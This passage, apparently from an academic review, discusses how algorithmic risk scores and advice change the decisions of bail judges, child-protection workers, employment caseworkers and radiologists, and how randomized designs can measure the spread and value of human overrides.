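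Rittenhouse and colleagues also find that racial gaps varied less from worker to worker after the rollout, and suggest that decisions may have become more consistent. The spread in racial gaps is different from the spread in leniency, because workers with the same gap can have different overall rates. If one worker investigates 60% of reports about Black children and 50% about white children, and another investigates 40% and 30%, both have a 10-point gap, but their overall rates are 20 points apart. Each worker's gap is also noisier than an overall rate because it combines the sampling error of two rates. With 100 reports about each group and rates near 50%, that error alone has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so correcting for it matters even more than usual.

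Later data suggest that the tool influenced some workers more than others. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) studies 76 hotline workers from December 2016 to the end of 2019. The 11 senior workers, who started before the tool was introduced, screened in more reports than newer colleagues at the same score. The newer workers' decisions followed the score more closely.

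Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced workers, so assignment wasn't fully random. Average scores were similar, at 13.3 for experienced workers and 13.0 for the others. The difference in screening rates remained after Cheng and Chouldechova controlled for recorded case characteristics, but their data begin after the rollout, so they couldn't check whether experienced workers had always investigated more.

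If the difference is real, staff turnover will gradually change the spread in Allegheny. A 10-point gap between two equally large groups of workers would add 25 squared points to the variance, and that added variance would disappear as the senior workers left, even if nobody changed their habits. The difference also limits what the consistency test can show, because the test covered only the 11 senior workers, whose decisions followed the score less closely than those of later hires.

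## Overrides by randomly assigned deciders in deployed systems

To learn whether judges improve on an algorithm's recommendations, and not just whether it has made their decisions more alike, researchers have to compare the judges' results with those the algorithm would have produced alone. Some of the algorithm's results are unobserved because researchers can see how defendants behave on release only if a judge releases them, a problem known as selective labels. Angelova and colleagues get around this by using the fact that judges in the mid-Atlantic bail court get comparable defendants but release different shares of them.

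The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release, and released 54% of those it recommended for detention. Overall, they overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. Defendants who stayed in jail because they couldn't pay money bail count as detained, so the judges may not have intended some of these overrides.

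### The algorithm at each judge's release rate

By law, these judges may consider only the risk of *misconduct*, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A judge who accepts more risk will release more people and probably see more misconduct, without being any worse at telling who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with what the algorithm would achieve at that judge's own release rate:

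effect of judge *j*'s discretion = M_j − M_alg(r_j)

Here r_j is the share of defendants the judge releases, and M_j is the share of those released who commit misconduct. M_alg(r_j) is what the misconduct rate would be if the court instead released the same number of people, starting with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does has an effect of zero, however strict or lenient the judge is.

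Court records give r_j and M_j directly, but not M_alg(r_j), because judges detained some of the people the algorithm would release. With invented figures, the calculation for a judge who releases 80% of defendants goes like this:

1. Take the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. Assignment is random, so the low-scoring defendants who go to one judge are as risky, on average, as those who go to another.
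2. Suppose strict judges release 80% of this group, and 11% of those they release commit misconduct. More lenient judges release 90% of the group, and 12% of those commit misconduct.
3. Extend the line through these two points to a release rate of 100%, where it reaches 13%. If a judge released the whole group, no outcomes would be missing, so 13% is an estimate of the group's average risk. It is also M_alg(80%), because this is the group the algorithm would release.
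4. Compare this with the judge's own record. If 16% of the people the judge released committed misconduct, the judge's discretion added 3 percentage points.

The study fits a line through the data for all 62 judges, adjusted for shift and period, at each of nine score cutoffs. The estimated misconduct rate under the algorithm rises from 11.5% when it releases 69% of defendants to 13.0% at 80% and 14.7% at 100%. Choosing whom to release by lottery would give a rate of 14.7% at any release rate. Unlike most uses of leniency as an instrument, this method does not assume that all judges rank defendants in the same order.

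### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges had more misconduct among the defendants they released than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate, while the other 10% had less. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than random selection. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, which amounts to about 300 extra offences and missed court dates a year.

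Among defendants the judges released, the misconduct rate was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if the court released everyone. Releasing everyone would still increase the number of defendants who commit misconduct, from about 13 to nearly 15 of every 100, because the court released only 83% of them.

In the raw data, 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The corrected figure of 90% is higher because sampling error spreads the estimates out. If judges' true effects follow a bell curve around 2.4 points and 90% of them are above zero, their standard deviation is about 1.9 points. Sampling error widens this to roughly 3.4, so some judges who are truly worse than the algorithm have estimates below zero by chance. A correction that doesn't assume a bell curve gives 92%. The other 10% is only about six of the 62 judges, and the individual estimates are too noisy to identify them reliably.

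### How far the extrapolation can mislead

These results depend heavily on extrapolation. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm can only be bounded between 0% and 98%, by assuming that the detained defendants would all have behaved well or all badly.

The line would be most misleading if every judge detained certain defendants. Suppose that 5% of defendants have threatened a witness and no judge releases them. If released, 60% of them would commit misconduct, compared with 14.5% of everyone else, so the true average is 16.8%. The judges' records contain no outcomes for the 5%, so the line would probably end near 14.5%. An algorithm that ignored threats would then look about 2 points better than it is, which is nearly all of the judges' estimated shortfall. The method is therefore weakest at detecting good judgment that all the judges share.

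Angelova and colleagues partly address this by extending each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is still between 87% and 90%. The range is narrow because at least one judge usually released everybody at the lower score cutoffs, so it seems that few low-scoring defendants would be detained by every judge.

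They also repeat the analysis with other methods and other definitions of misconduct:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Flexible curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and period | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
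| New arrests for violence only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |

The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm holds in every version. The finding that most did worse than chance is much less certain, and even the main estimate of 69% has a standard error of 14 points. The judges' average misconduct rate is only about one point above the lottery's, so a small change in the line's endpoint moves many judges from one side of the lottery's rate to the other.

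### What marks the better judges

To study what the better judges do differently, Angelova and colleagues put 19 judges in a "high-skill" group. Each had more than a 10% chance of truly beating the algorithm, so the group probably includes some who don't. The group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the other 43 judges' rate was 3.5 points higher. Some of this difference is luck, because the same cases were used to group the judges and to compare them.

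The better judges did not override the algorithm significantly less often than the others, and they did not differ clearly in experience, sex, race, party or legal training. Former police officers did worse, by about 2.5 points relative to the algorithm, which was the only clear difference in background.

Both groups also treated the facts that go into the score in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two groups would have had almost equal misconduct rates if they had followed these predictions. The better judges' actual decisions were 1.7 points better than their predicted ones, and the other judges' were 2.8 points worse. The better judges seem to have had good reasons for departing from their usual pattern, while the others mostly added noise.

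The case files suggest some of those reasons. Compared with the better judges, the weaker ones were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk, and more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that does predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race and sex.

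The weaker judges also reacted more to recent events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their unrelated defendants over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.06). This occasion noise shows up as overrides because the judges mostly detained people whom the algorithm recommended for release.

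The better judges' advantage may also come from the conditions they set for release. For defendants with the same score, they ordered supervision 13 percentage points more often and drug or alcohol treatment 9 points more often, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of the advantage comes from these conditions rather than from better choices about whom to release. The court benefits either way, but teaching judges to predict risk would not reproduce that part of the advantage.

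### Judges who face an election

A judge may override less often because they are under more pressure. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges before and after a partisan election. Their data cover 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for reelection in 2017. Just before the vote, these 17 became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

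Misconduct changed little, so the extra detentions seem to have prevented few offences or missed court dates. The algorithm hadn't changed, and judges had no obvious reason to trust it more in those months. They more likely feared blame, since a crime by someone released against the algorithm's advice could lose them votes. A court that tracks adherence would have seen the rise as growing confidence in the tool. The online appendix by Angelova and colleagues shows that the two sets of judges had very similar defendants, with the same share recommended for detention (20%), so a different mix of cases is an unlikely explanation.

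### Override rates and later results

A simpler way to study the value of overrides is to check whether people who override more often get worse results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li did this for hiring managers in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). According to a summary by Angelova and colleagues, managers who often overrode an algorithm's hiring recommendations made worse hires overall.

This comparison doesn't require estimating how rejected applicants would have performed. But companies don't usually assign applicants to managers at random. A manager in a town with few good applicants may have to override the algorithm to fill a post, and will also end up with weaker staff. High override rates would then be correlated with poor results even if every override was sensible.

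Even with random assignment, the override rate is a crude measure of a decider's judgment. Among the bail judges, each additional percentage point of overrides was associated with about 0.2 points more misconduct relative to the algorithm, though this could be due to chance. Differences in override rates left most of the gap between the better and weaker judges unexplained.

### Swedish jobseekers and their caseworkers

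Rambjer (2025) used both methods in *Prediction versus Discretion*, a study of Sweden's public employment service. People who lose their jobs register online and book an open slot for a remote meeting, without knowing which caseworker they will meet. The service assigns caseworkers to slots in no systematic way, and every caseworker rotates through every type of slot. Jobseekers' characteristics strongly predict their algorithmic scores but are almost unrelated to how often their caseworker overrides the algorithm.

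The algorithm uses 26 facts to predict whether someone will find work within six months. It recommends that most people search on their own, and that those with poor prospects enter a programme such as coaching or training. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score. They make the decision, while private firms provide the coaching and a separate unit checks that people are looking for work. A caseworker is therefore unlikely to affect someone's job prospects much except through the decision.

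Rambjer's data cover 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The caseworkers overrode 13.5% of recommendations overall, including 9% of recommendations to search alone and 54% of recommendations for a programme. This pattern is very similar to the bail court's.

One of the service's aims is to reserve programmes for the people who need them most. If it succeeds, the people left to search alone should be those who find work easily. Rambjer therefore measures the percentage of them who have full-time work within six months, and uses the method of Angelova and colleagues to estimate what it would be if the algorithm decided who searched alone. With the same share of people searching alone, the percentage in work was 1.3 points lower under the caseworkers than under the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

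This shortfall doesn't appear in the raw figures, which are nearly equal at 56.5% for the caseworkers and 56.6% for the algorithm. But the caseworkers left 87% of people to search alone, while the algorithm would have left 91%, so the caseworkers' more selective group should have done better.

Unlike most of the bail judges, 71% of the caseworkers did better than random assignment. The algorithm's figure is 1.8 points above random, so a shortfall of 1.3 leaves the caseworkers about 0.5 points above it. (One sentence in the paper puts them 0.5 points below random, but its other figures imply a gain.)

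Managers' choices mattered almost as much as the caseworkers' overrides. The service raises the score needed to search for work alone as people stay unemployed for longer, which moves programme places from newly unemployed people with poor prospects to people who have been unemployed for some time. Without this rule, the algorithm would have been 2.8 points above random instead of 1.8. The algorithm-alone counterfactual therefore includes some human influence that comparisons between caseworkers cannot detect.

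### When prediction isn't the goal

In bail, detaining the riskiest defendants prevents the most misconduct, but the people with the worst job prospects aren't necessarily those an employment programme helps most. The Swedish service also wants to raise employment overall, so a caseworker might reasonably give a place to someone with better prospects who would gain more from it.

Rambjer finds that caseworkers who override more have lower total employment among their jobseekers, which suggests they are not making this trade successfully. Compared with never overriding, overriding at the average rate lowers the chance of full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. It also lowers cumulative earnings by about 3% after both six months and a year. Programmes may reduce employment at first by taking time away from the job search, and the estimated effect on employment after a year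 is smaller and could be zero. The data end too early to show whether training helps jobseekers later.

Caseworkers' own explanations show that many overrides have other purposes. They must give a reason when they reject a recommendation for job-search coaching. These are the main reasons they gave for letting people search alone, with the share who found work within six months compared with the average for all jobseekers:

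| Recorded reason | Jobseekers | Employment compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job or will soon start one | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Has a good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 |
| Already gets help from an organisation funded by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 |
| Declines the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

Only about a fifth of these overrides were explicitly based on a forecast, and those forecasts were fairly good. Rambjer takes this as evidence that bad prediction can't explain the whole shortfall. However, people who had been offered coaching had usually been unemployed for at least six months, so they may not be comparable with the average jobseeker. The last three groups, more than a third of the total, found work much less often than average. The measure counts these decisions as mistakes, even though under the service's rules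 people who sit on a company's board or already get help elsewhere are excluded, and caseworkers are supposed to take jobseekers' wishes into account.

The explanations cover a minority of overrides, because most went in the other direction, from searching alone to a programme. The data contain no reasons for these overrides, although caseworkers needed a committee's approval if the programme was job-search coaching. Some may reflect concern about equal access. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16% of immigrants and 7% of people born in Sweden. Rambjer finds this gap too large to be justified by the difference in their job prospects. After caseworkers' overrides, the shares were 15% and 13%. Overrides were associated with lower employment among people born in Sweden and had no clear effect on employment among immigrants.

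The bail study is less open to this objection because the law gives judges a single aim. Its results also hold for several kinds of misconduct, and for defendants of different races, ages and levels of education. But judges don't always pursue the legal aim. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges in pretrial hearings who, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, cited risk scores selectively to justify harsher treatment. If a judge detains someone to avoid bad publicity, the estimate correctly shows that the decision did nothing to prevent misconduct, but it doesn't show that the judge misjudged the risk.

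### The amount and the value of human influence

An override counts as human influence even if it makes the outcome worse. The bail judges changed the result in 18% of cases, and most of the judges made misconduct more common by doing so. An institution therefore needs to measure separately how much its deciders change (the *amount* of their influence) and whether those changes improve results (its *value*). The spread between deciders is evidence only about the amount.

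Two hypothetical courts, North and South, use the same algorithm for similar defendants. Each court has a strict judge and a lenient judge, who each hear 100 cases. The algorithm recommends release in 80 of each judge's cases. In both courts, the strict judge detains ten of these 80 defendants and releases five of the other 20, while the lenient judge detains five of the 80 and releases ten of the 20.

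In North, 40% of the people the judges detain against the recommendation would have committed misconduct, compared with 20% of those they release against it. In South, the percentages are the other way round:

| | North, strict | North, lenient | South, strict | South, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 75 | 85 | 75 | 85 |
| Overrides | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Released defendants who commit misconduct | 7 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
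| Same, if the algorithm chose the same number | 9 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Effect of the judge's discretion | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |

The two courts have the same leniencies and the same override rate, but North's judges prevent three cases of misconduct for every 200 defendants, while South's judges add three. If both courts required judges to follow every recommendation, each judge would release 80 defendants and the spread in leniency would disappear, but misconduct would rise in North and fall in South.

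A real court is likely to have both kinds of judge. In the mid-Atlantic court, the 19 better judges heard 21% of the cases. If the court let only those 19 keep their discretion and had the others follow the algorithm's ranking at their existing release rates, the overall misconduct rate would be about 0.3 points below the algorithm's instead of 2.4 points above it. All of that improvement would come from removing the weaker judges' overrides. The calculation is optimistic because the court would have to pick the better judges using noisy records.

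A judge's past record partly predicts later performance. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's estimated misconduct rate, relative to the algorithm, was one point higher in the first half, it was on average 0.69 points higher in the second, with a standard error of 0.27. This relationship is too uncertain to justify taking discretion away from a particular judge. It better supports giving judges regular feedback, which Angelova and colleagues suggest could teach them which facts outside the score are worth acting on.

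## Experiments that randomize the advice

The bail judges and the Swedish caseworkers always saw the algorithm's recommendation, so their records can't show what they would have decided without it. An office can find out by showing the advice in a random half of cases and hiding it in the rest. A new chief judge or a different mix of arrests then affects both halves alike, which a comparison of decisions before and after a rollout can't guarantee.

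### Crossing two random assignments

To measure the spread this way, an office needs to randomly assign each case to one of several judges and then, separately, toss a coin to decide whether that judge sees the advice. In this *crossed design*, every judge hears comparable cases of both kinds over the same period. Each judge therefore has one leniency with the advice and another without it, and the office can estimate the variance of each across judges, σ̂²_shown and σ̂²_hidden, with the same correction for sampling error as before. The difference σ̂²_shown − σ̂²_hidden estimates the effect of the advice on the variance.

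In the earlier example of a court with 50 judges, the true spread might be 5 points without the advice and 3 points with it, with each judge hearing 100 cases under each condition. Sampling error adds about 24 squared points to both variances, so the plug-in variances are 49 and 33. Their difference, 16, is correct without adjustment because the two errors cancel. The correction still matters for proportions, because the variance fell by 64% but the plug-in figures give a fall of only a third.

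Easy shifts also distort the results less when the advice is randomized. If the office tosses a coin for each case to decide whether the judge sees the advice, a judge who happens to get an easy shift will have a higher release rate both with and without it, and most of that increase cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

The same data show whether the advice moves all the judges in the same way. A judge's *response* is the difference between that judge's two leniencies, and its variance across judges is

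Var(response) = σ²_shown + σ²_hidden − 2 Cov(shown, hidden)

The two release rates come from different cases, so their covariance contains no sampling error as long as the analyst compares cases from different shifts. If the advice shrinks every judge's personal tendency by 40%, the covariance is 15 and the variance of the responses is 9 + 25 − 30 = 4. If the covariance is 12 instead, the variance of the responses is 10, which means some judges rely on the advice more than others.

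This takes many cases. With 100 of each kind per judge, the 95% confidence interval for the fall of 16 runs from about −5 to 37, compared with 7 to 25 with 400 of each kind.

An office could instead randomize the judges, so that 25 always see the advice and 25 never do. This is easier to run if the tool requires training, but it compares different people, and one group may get most of the unusual judges by chance. If leniencies follow a bell curve, the difference between the two groups' variances would have a standard error of about 7.7 squared points even with unlimited cases per judge. In the crossed design, the error shrinks towards zero as each judge decides more cases, because the same 50 judges decide cases both with and without the advice.

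### One commissioner in Dane County

The best-known trial of this kind could not measure a spread. The A2J Lab, a research group at Harvard Law School, ran it in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. An official called a commissioner decided whether people under arrest could go free on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or had to pay cash bail. The commissioner got a printout with the Public Safety Assessment's scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) are confident that nearly every case was handled according to its number, because everyone in the courtroom could see the number and the software blocked printing in odd-numbered cases.

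On average, the printout hardly changed the decisions. In the 1,891 first-year cases that Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 705 people in each group, or about 75%, got a signature bond. But Greiner and colleagues found that the printout led to more signature bonds for people with a new-crime score of 2 and fewer for those with scores of 4 to 6. In the full 30 months of data, summarized in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the printout lowered the share of signature bonds at a score of 5 from 58% to 45%.

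None of this led to a detectable change in new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues suspect that the scores ranked people's risk poorly in this county. They also estimate that the bail decision affected the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested.

The trial shows how much adherence can overstate the influence of advice. The figures in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, imply that decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with a printout and in 69.9% of cases without one, when the commissioner hadn't seen the recommendation. The advice accounts for the 5.6-point difference (standard error 2.0). An ordinary court log would have contained only the 75.5% figure.

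Randomizing the advice also gets around part of the selective labels problem. Suppose the commissioner releases 75 of every 100 people in each group. With the advice, 60 of them behave well and 15 don't. Without it, 58 behave well and 17 don't. Let B be the number in every 100 who would behave well if released. B is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. The commissioner wrongly detains B − 60 people with the advice and B − 58 without it. The advice therefore prevents two wrong detentions and two wrong releases per 100 cases, or four mistakes in total, whatever B is.

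When Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison with the real data, they found no significant improvement in accuracy. They could only bound how the algorithm would have done alone, but the bounds were tight enough to show that always following its recommendation would have produced more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime.

Angelova and colleagues found that an algorithm would have done better than 90% of bail judges, which seems to contradict this result. But they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Dane County's algorithm was much harsher than its commissioner. In the cases without a printout, it recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the commissioner set it 25.2% of the time. Most people would have behaved well without cash bail, so a harsher rule imposes it unnecessarily in many cases. This accuracy measure counts those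 cases as mistakes, even if the rule ranks people sensibly.

Like the leniency instruments, the calculation needs an exclusion assumption, here that the advice affects behaviour only through the bail decision. But according to Greiner and colleagues, pretrial staff normally used the recommended level of supervision in cases with a printout and their own judgment in the others, so the advice could also have affected behaviour through supervision.

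Commissioner Jason Hanson heard the "overwhelming majority" of the cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes the trial as having a single judge, but PBS Wisconsin reports on a hearing in which another commissioner, Asmus, said a signature bond would "go along with" the assessment. Either way, the trial shows how one person responded to advice. It can't show whether advice makes different deciders' decisions more alike, or whether others would have responded as Hanson did.

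Greiner and colleagues report that the printout roughly halved the variance of bail amounts, with the standard deviation falling from $59,787 to $42,767. This is variation between cases, nearly all of them decided by the same person, so it is not evidence on the spread between deciders. A few large bails could also account for the drop, since most people paid nothing and the highest bail was $1 million. With 1,131 cases in each group, two extra $1 million bails in the group without the printout would be enough to explain the whole difference.

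### Social workers and employment caseworkers

Many more people took part in the child protection trial in *Better Together?*, which covered 4,681 children over 17 months. The agency drew its teams from about 170 workers. The risk score reduced injuries but did not lead teams to investigate more of the high-scoring children. Preliminary results suggested that they investigated fewer high-scoring families and more low-scoring ones.

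A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score. The tool seems to have helped them choose better, because they investigated more of the children who came to harm and fewer of those in better health. An agency that judged the tool by how closely teams followed the score would have concluded that it failed.

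This trial can't provide a spread either, for a different reason. The agency randomized the advice, but it didn't choose the members of each team at random. Three or four teams of about five members met each weekday, and each team had to decide unanimously. If a worker's teams investigate unusually often, the cause could be that worker, the worker's usual colleagues, or the days they tend to meet.

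The trial randomized households, and a family reported again stayed in its original group. This design is worth copying because it avoids a problem in Dane County, where the same person could have one case with a printout and a later one without. A commissioner who remembered the first printout could guess what the second would have contained.

A trial in the Swiss canton of Fribourg came closer to a crossed design. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) studied 86 employment caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each person would be out of work. Caseworkers first recorded their own predictions, then saw the algorithm's for a random half of their jobseekers.

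The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. Instead, the caseworkers became more likely to hold a second meeting within a month with jobseekers whom the algorithm expected to find work quickly. These jobseekers then left unemployment faster. The caseworkers' use of sanctions and training programmes stayed much the same, as did the number of job applications they required.

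The algorithm's predictions were poor, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own predictions. Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting their reputations. If someone with a good forecast stays unemployed, a supervisor may blame the caseworker, who therefore has a reason to put extra effort into that case. When caseworkers didn't see the algorithm's forecast, they held no more early meetings with people they themselves expected to find work soon than with others, which suggests they weren't simply choosing easy cases. This supports the reputational explanation, though it is still an inference from the pattern of meetings. It also fits the earlier prediction that fear of blame can change decisions even when the advice adds no information.

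Arni and Körtner use caseworker fixed effects to remove differences between caseworkers, because they want the average effect of the predictions. One could estimate from the same data how much those differences changed, but the estimate would be very noisy because each caseworker had only about 18 jobseekers of each kind. If about 20% had an early second meeting, chance alone would give caseworkers' rates a standard deviation of roughly 9 percentage points.

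How the offices assigned jobseekers to caseworkers would also matter. Randomizing the advice within each caseload is enough to estimate how each caseworker responds to it, whatever kind of jobseekers that caseworker has. But comparing how lenient caseworkers are requires similar caseloads.

### Randomizing judges in Pakistan

By far the largest of these trials randomized the deciders. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that draws on the country's statutes and court rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to one of three groups. The first got the assistant and training in using it for judicial work. The second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

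The specific training raised use of the assistant fourfold compared with the general course. Judges used it mainly for legal research and help with drafting. Courts where more judges had both the assistant and the specific training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' written opinions were no worse and perhaps a little better.

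These results cover how much judges produce and how well they write, but not whether two judges would decide the same case alike, which would be useful to add. JudgeGPT doesn't issue a standard recommendation for each case, so there is no adherence rate and no algorithm-alone counterfactual. Measuring the spread between judges requires neither, since it depends only on their decisions.

The trial is large enough to make this worthwhile. If the three groups were equal in size and evenly distributed across courts, each court would have about four judges in each group. That is far too few to estimate the spread among judges in one court, but pooling all 118 courts would give a standard error of about 7% of the variance in each group, if every judge had plenty of comparable cases. In practice, the error would be larger because Pakistan's civil judges, magistrates and sessions judges hear different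 kinds of cases, and researchers would have to compare judges who hear the same kind.

### When advice in one case affects another

Trials that randomize by case assume that seeing advice in one case doesn't change the decision in another. Imai and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for Dane County because they use only each person's first hearing in the study, and they report a test that supports it.

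Hanson gave a reason to doubt it. According to Greiner and colleagues, the commissioner said that growing familiarity with the tool made it easier to guess what the scores would have been in cases without a printout. The guesses may often have been wrong, since the staff who prepared the scores could search more records. But the more a decider applies lessons from the advice to cases without it, the more alike the two groups become, and the more the trial understates the effect of the advice.

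This kind of spillover can badly distort a comparison of spreads. Suppose a court's variance would be 25 squared points if no judge had ever seen the tool, and is 9 in cases with the advice. If judges carry over half of the shrinkage in their personal tendencies to cases without the advice, the variance in those cases is 16. The trial then finds that the advice reduces the variance by 7, when the full reduction is 16.

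Spillover can also run the other way, from cases without advice to cases with it. Raji and Liu start from evidence that people like to decide consistently. A judge who sees a score in only half of cases may ignore it so as to treat everyone the same, but might use it if it were always there. They model a judge's *responsiveness*, the chance that the judge follows a recommendation that differs from the judge's own decision, as

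responsiveness = b + a × (share of the judge's cases so far that came with advice)

In two other versions of the model, the judge's responsiveness falls. In one, it falls as the judge sees more high-risk warnings, because the judge can act on only so many of them. In the other, it falls as the judge sees the algorithm make more mistakes.

The table applies the first version and the warnings version to an invented court where the algorithm would set cash bail for 20 more people per 100 than the judges would. In the first row, b is 0.3 and a is 0.4. In the second row, half of all recommendations are warnings, and responsiveness starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.4 times the share of cases with a warning.

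| | Effect if every judge sees advice in half of cases | Effect if some judges always see it and others never do |
|---|---|---|
| Judges respond more as they see more advice | 0.5 × 20 = 10 points | 0.7 × 20 = 14 points |
| Judges respond less as they see more warnings | 0.4 × 20 = 8 points | 0.3 × 20 = 6 points |

Both trials would give advice in the same number of cases, and possibly in exactly the same cases. Their results differ because they distribute those cases differently among the judges. If the court plans to show the advice in every case, the second column is the relevant one, and a trial that randomizes by case could produce an estimate that is too high or too low.

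Raji and Liu also simulated this with the Dane County data. They divided the real cases among two or three simulated judges and used the models to determine when each judge would follow the recommendation. Changing how the advised cases were distributed among the judges altered the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, though the first-year data included only 154 of them. It had little effect for white men. Because the simulated judges were designed to respond to exposure, the simulation shows how much such behaviour could matter but doesn't test whether real judges behave this way.

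As Raji and Liu point out, the test by Imai and colleagues can't detect a judge who would behave differently if the advice came with every case. The test shuffles which cases get the advice and checks whether decisions depend on the order. Every shuffle leaves the share of cases with advice at about one half, and after enough cases, a judge's average exposure to the advice hardly changes from one case to the next.

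Randomizing by both judge and case can measure spillover, the effect of seeing advice in some cases on a judge's decisions in others. The court first randomly assigns each judge to see advice in none, half or all of their cases, then randomly picks which cases come with advice for judges in the middle group. Economists have tested job-search help similarly, offering it to different shares of jobseekers in different labour markets. If judges in the middle group decide their unadvised cases differently from judges who never see advice, the difference is spillover. If they decide their advised cases differently from judges who always see it, the difference is the effect of greater exposure to advice. Randomizing by judge still doesn't prevent spillover between colleagues, since a judge without the tool can ask one who has it.

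To estimate a spread, the analyst should compare only judges with the same share of advised cases. If one judge sees advice in 60% of cases and another in 10%, they may come to rely on it to different degrees, in which case the trial itself will have created some of the spread it measures. This restriction makes estimates from the two-level design less precise. Dividing 50 judges into three groups leaves about 17 in each, and a variance estimated from 17 judges has a standard error of at least 35%, however many cases they hear.

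A court of that size would do better to give all its judges the same share of cases with advice and change that share over time. It could withhold the advice from every judge for some months, then show it to all of them in a random half of cases. If decisions in the unadvised cases then differ from those in the first period, the cause could be spillover or anything else that changed in the meantime. The months without advice have to come first, because judges can't forget what they have learned from the tool.

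## Studies in which many people judge the same case

Even when a court randomly assigns both judges and advice to cases, only one judge decides each case, so researchers can only put bounds on how often two judges would decide the same case differently. If several people judge the same case, researchers can count directly how often they agree.

Having many people judge the same case is easiest when a file contains nearly everything a decider would see, as in radiology. In a *reader study*, several radiologists interpret the same set of past scans. No patient depends on their answers and nobody can sue them for overruling the software, so they may defer to it less than they would in a hospital. Experts' time is expensive, so the studies are often small. With seven radiologists, the standard error of the estimated variance among radiologists in general is more than half the variance itself,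 however many scans they read. Researchers also tend to include a higher proportion of diseased or difficult cases than a hospital normally sees, which affects how often readers agree.

### Separating level, pattern and occasion noise

Suppose two radiologists each look at the same two X-rays and rate the chance of pneumonia in each one from 0 to 100. They rate each X-ray twice without an AI's advice and twice with it, waiting long enough between sessions to forget their earlier answers.

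| | Two ratings without advice | Two ratings with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A, first X-ray | 80, 72 | 74, 70 |
| Radiologist A, second X-ray | 48, 40 | 34, 30 |
| Radiologist B, first X-ray | 48, 40 | 58, 54 |
| Radiologist B, second X-ray | 40, 32 | 42, 38 |

The occasion noise appears in the difference between each person's two ratings of the same X-ray, which is 8 points without the advice and 4 with it. The level noise appears in the difference between the overall averages, which are 60 for A and 40 for B without the advice, and 52 and 48 with it. The pattern noise appears in how the gap between A and B changes from one X-ray to the other. Without the advice, A's average rating is 32 points above B's for the first X-ray and 8 above for the second. With it, A's average is 16 points above B's for the first and 8 below for the second. In both conditions, each gap is 12 points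 from the average gap.

If these are the only ratings the two could give, the variances in squared points are:

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level noise | 100 | 4 | −96% |
| Pattern noise | 36 | 36 | 0% |
| Occasion noise | 16 | 4 | −75% |
| Total | 152 | 44 | −71% |

The two radiologists still differ by 16 points on the first X-ray, and their order has reversed on the second. A hospital that gave each X-ray to only one radiologist could estimate only the level noise, so it might miss these differences and conclude that it hardly mattered any more who read a scan. With real data, the analyst would also have to correct for sampling error, because an average of two ratings still contains some occasion noise.

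### Radiologists with and without AI

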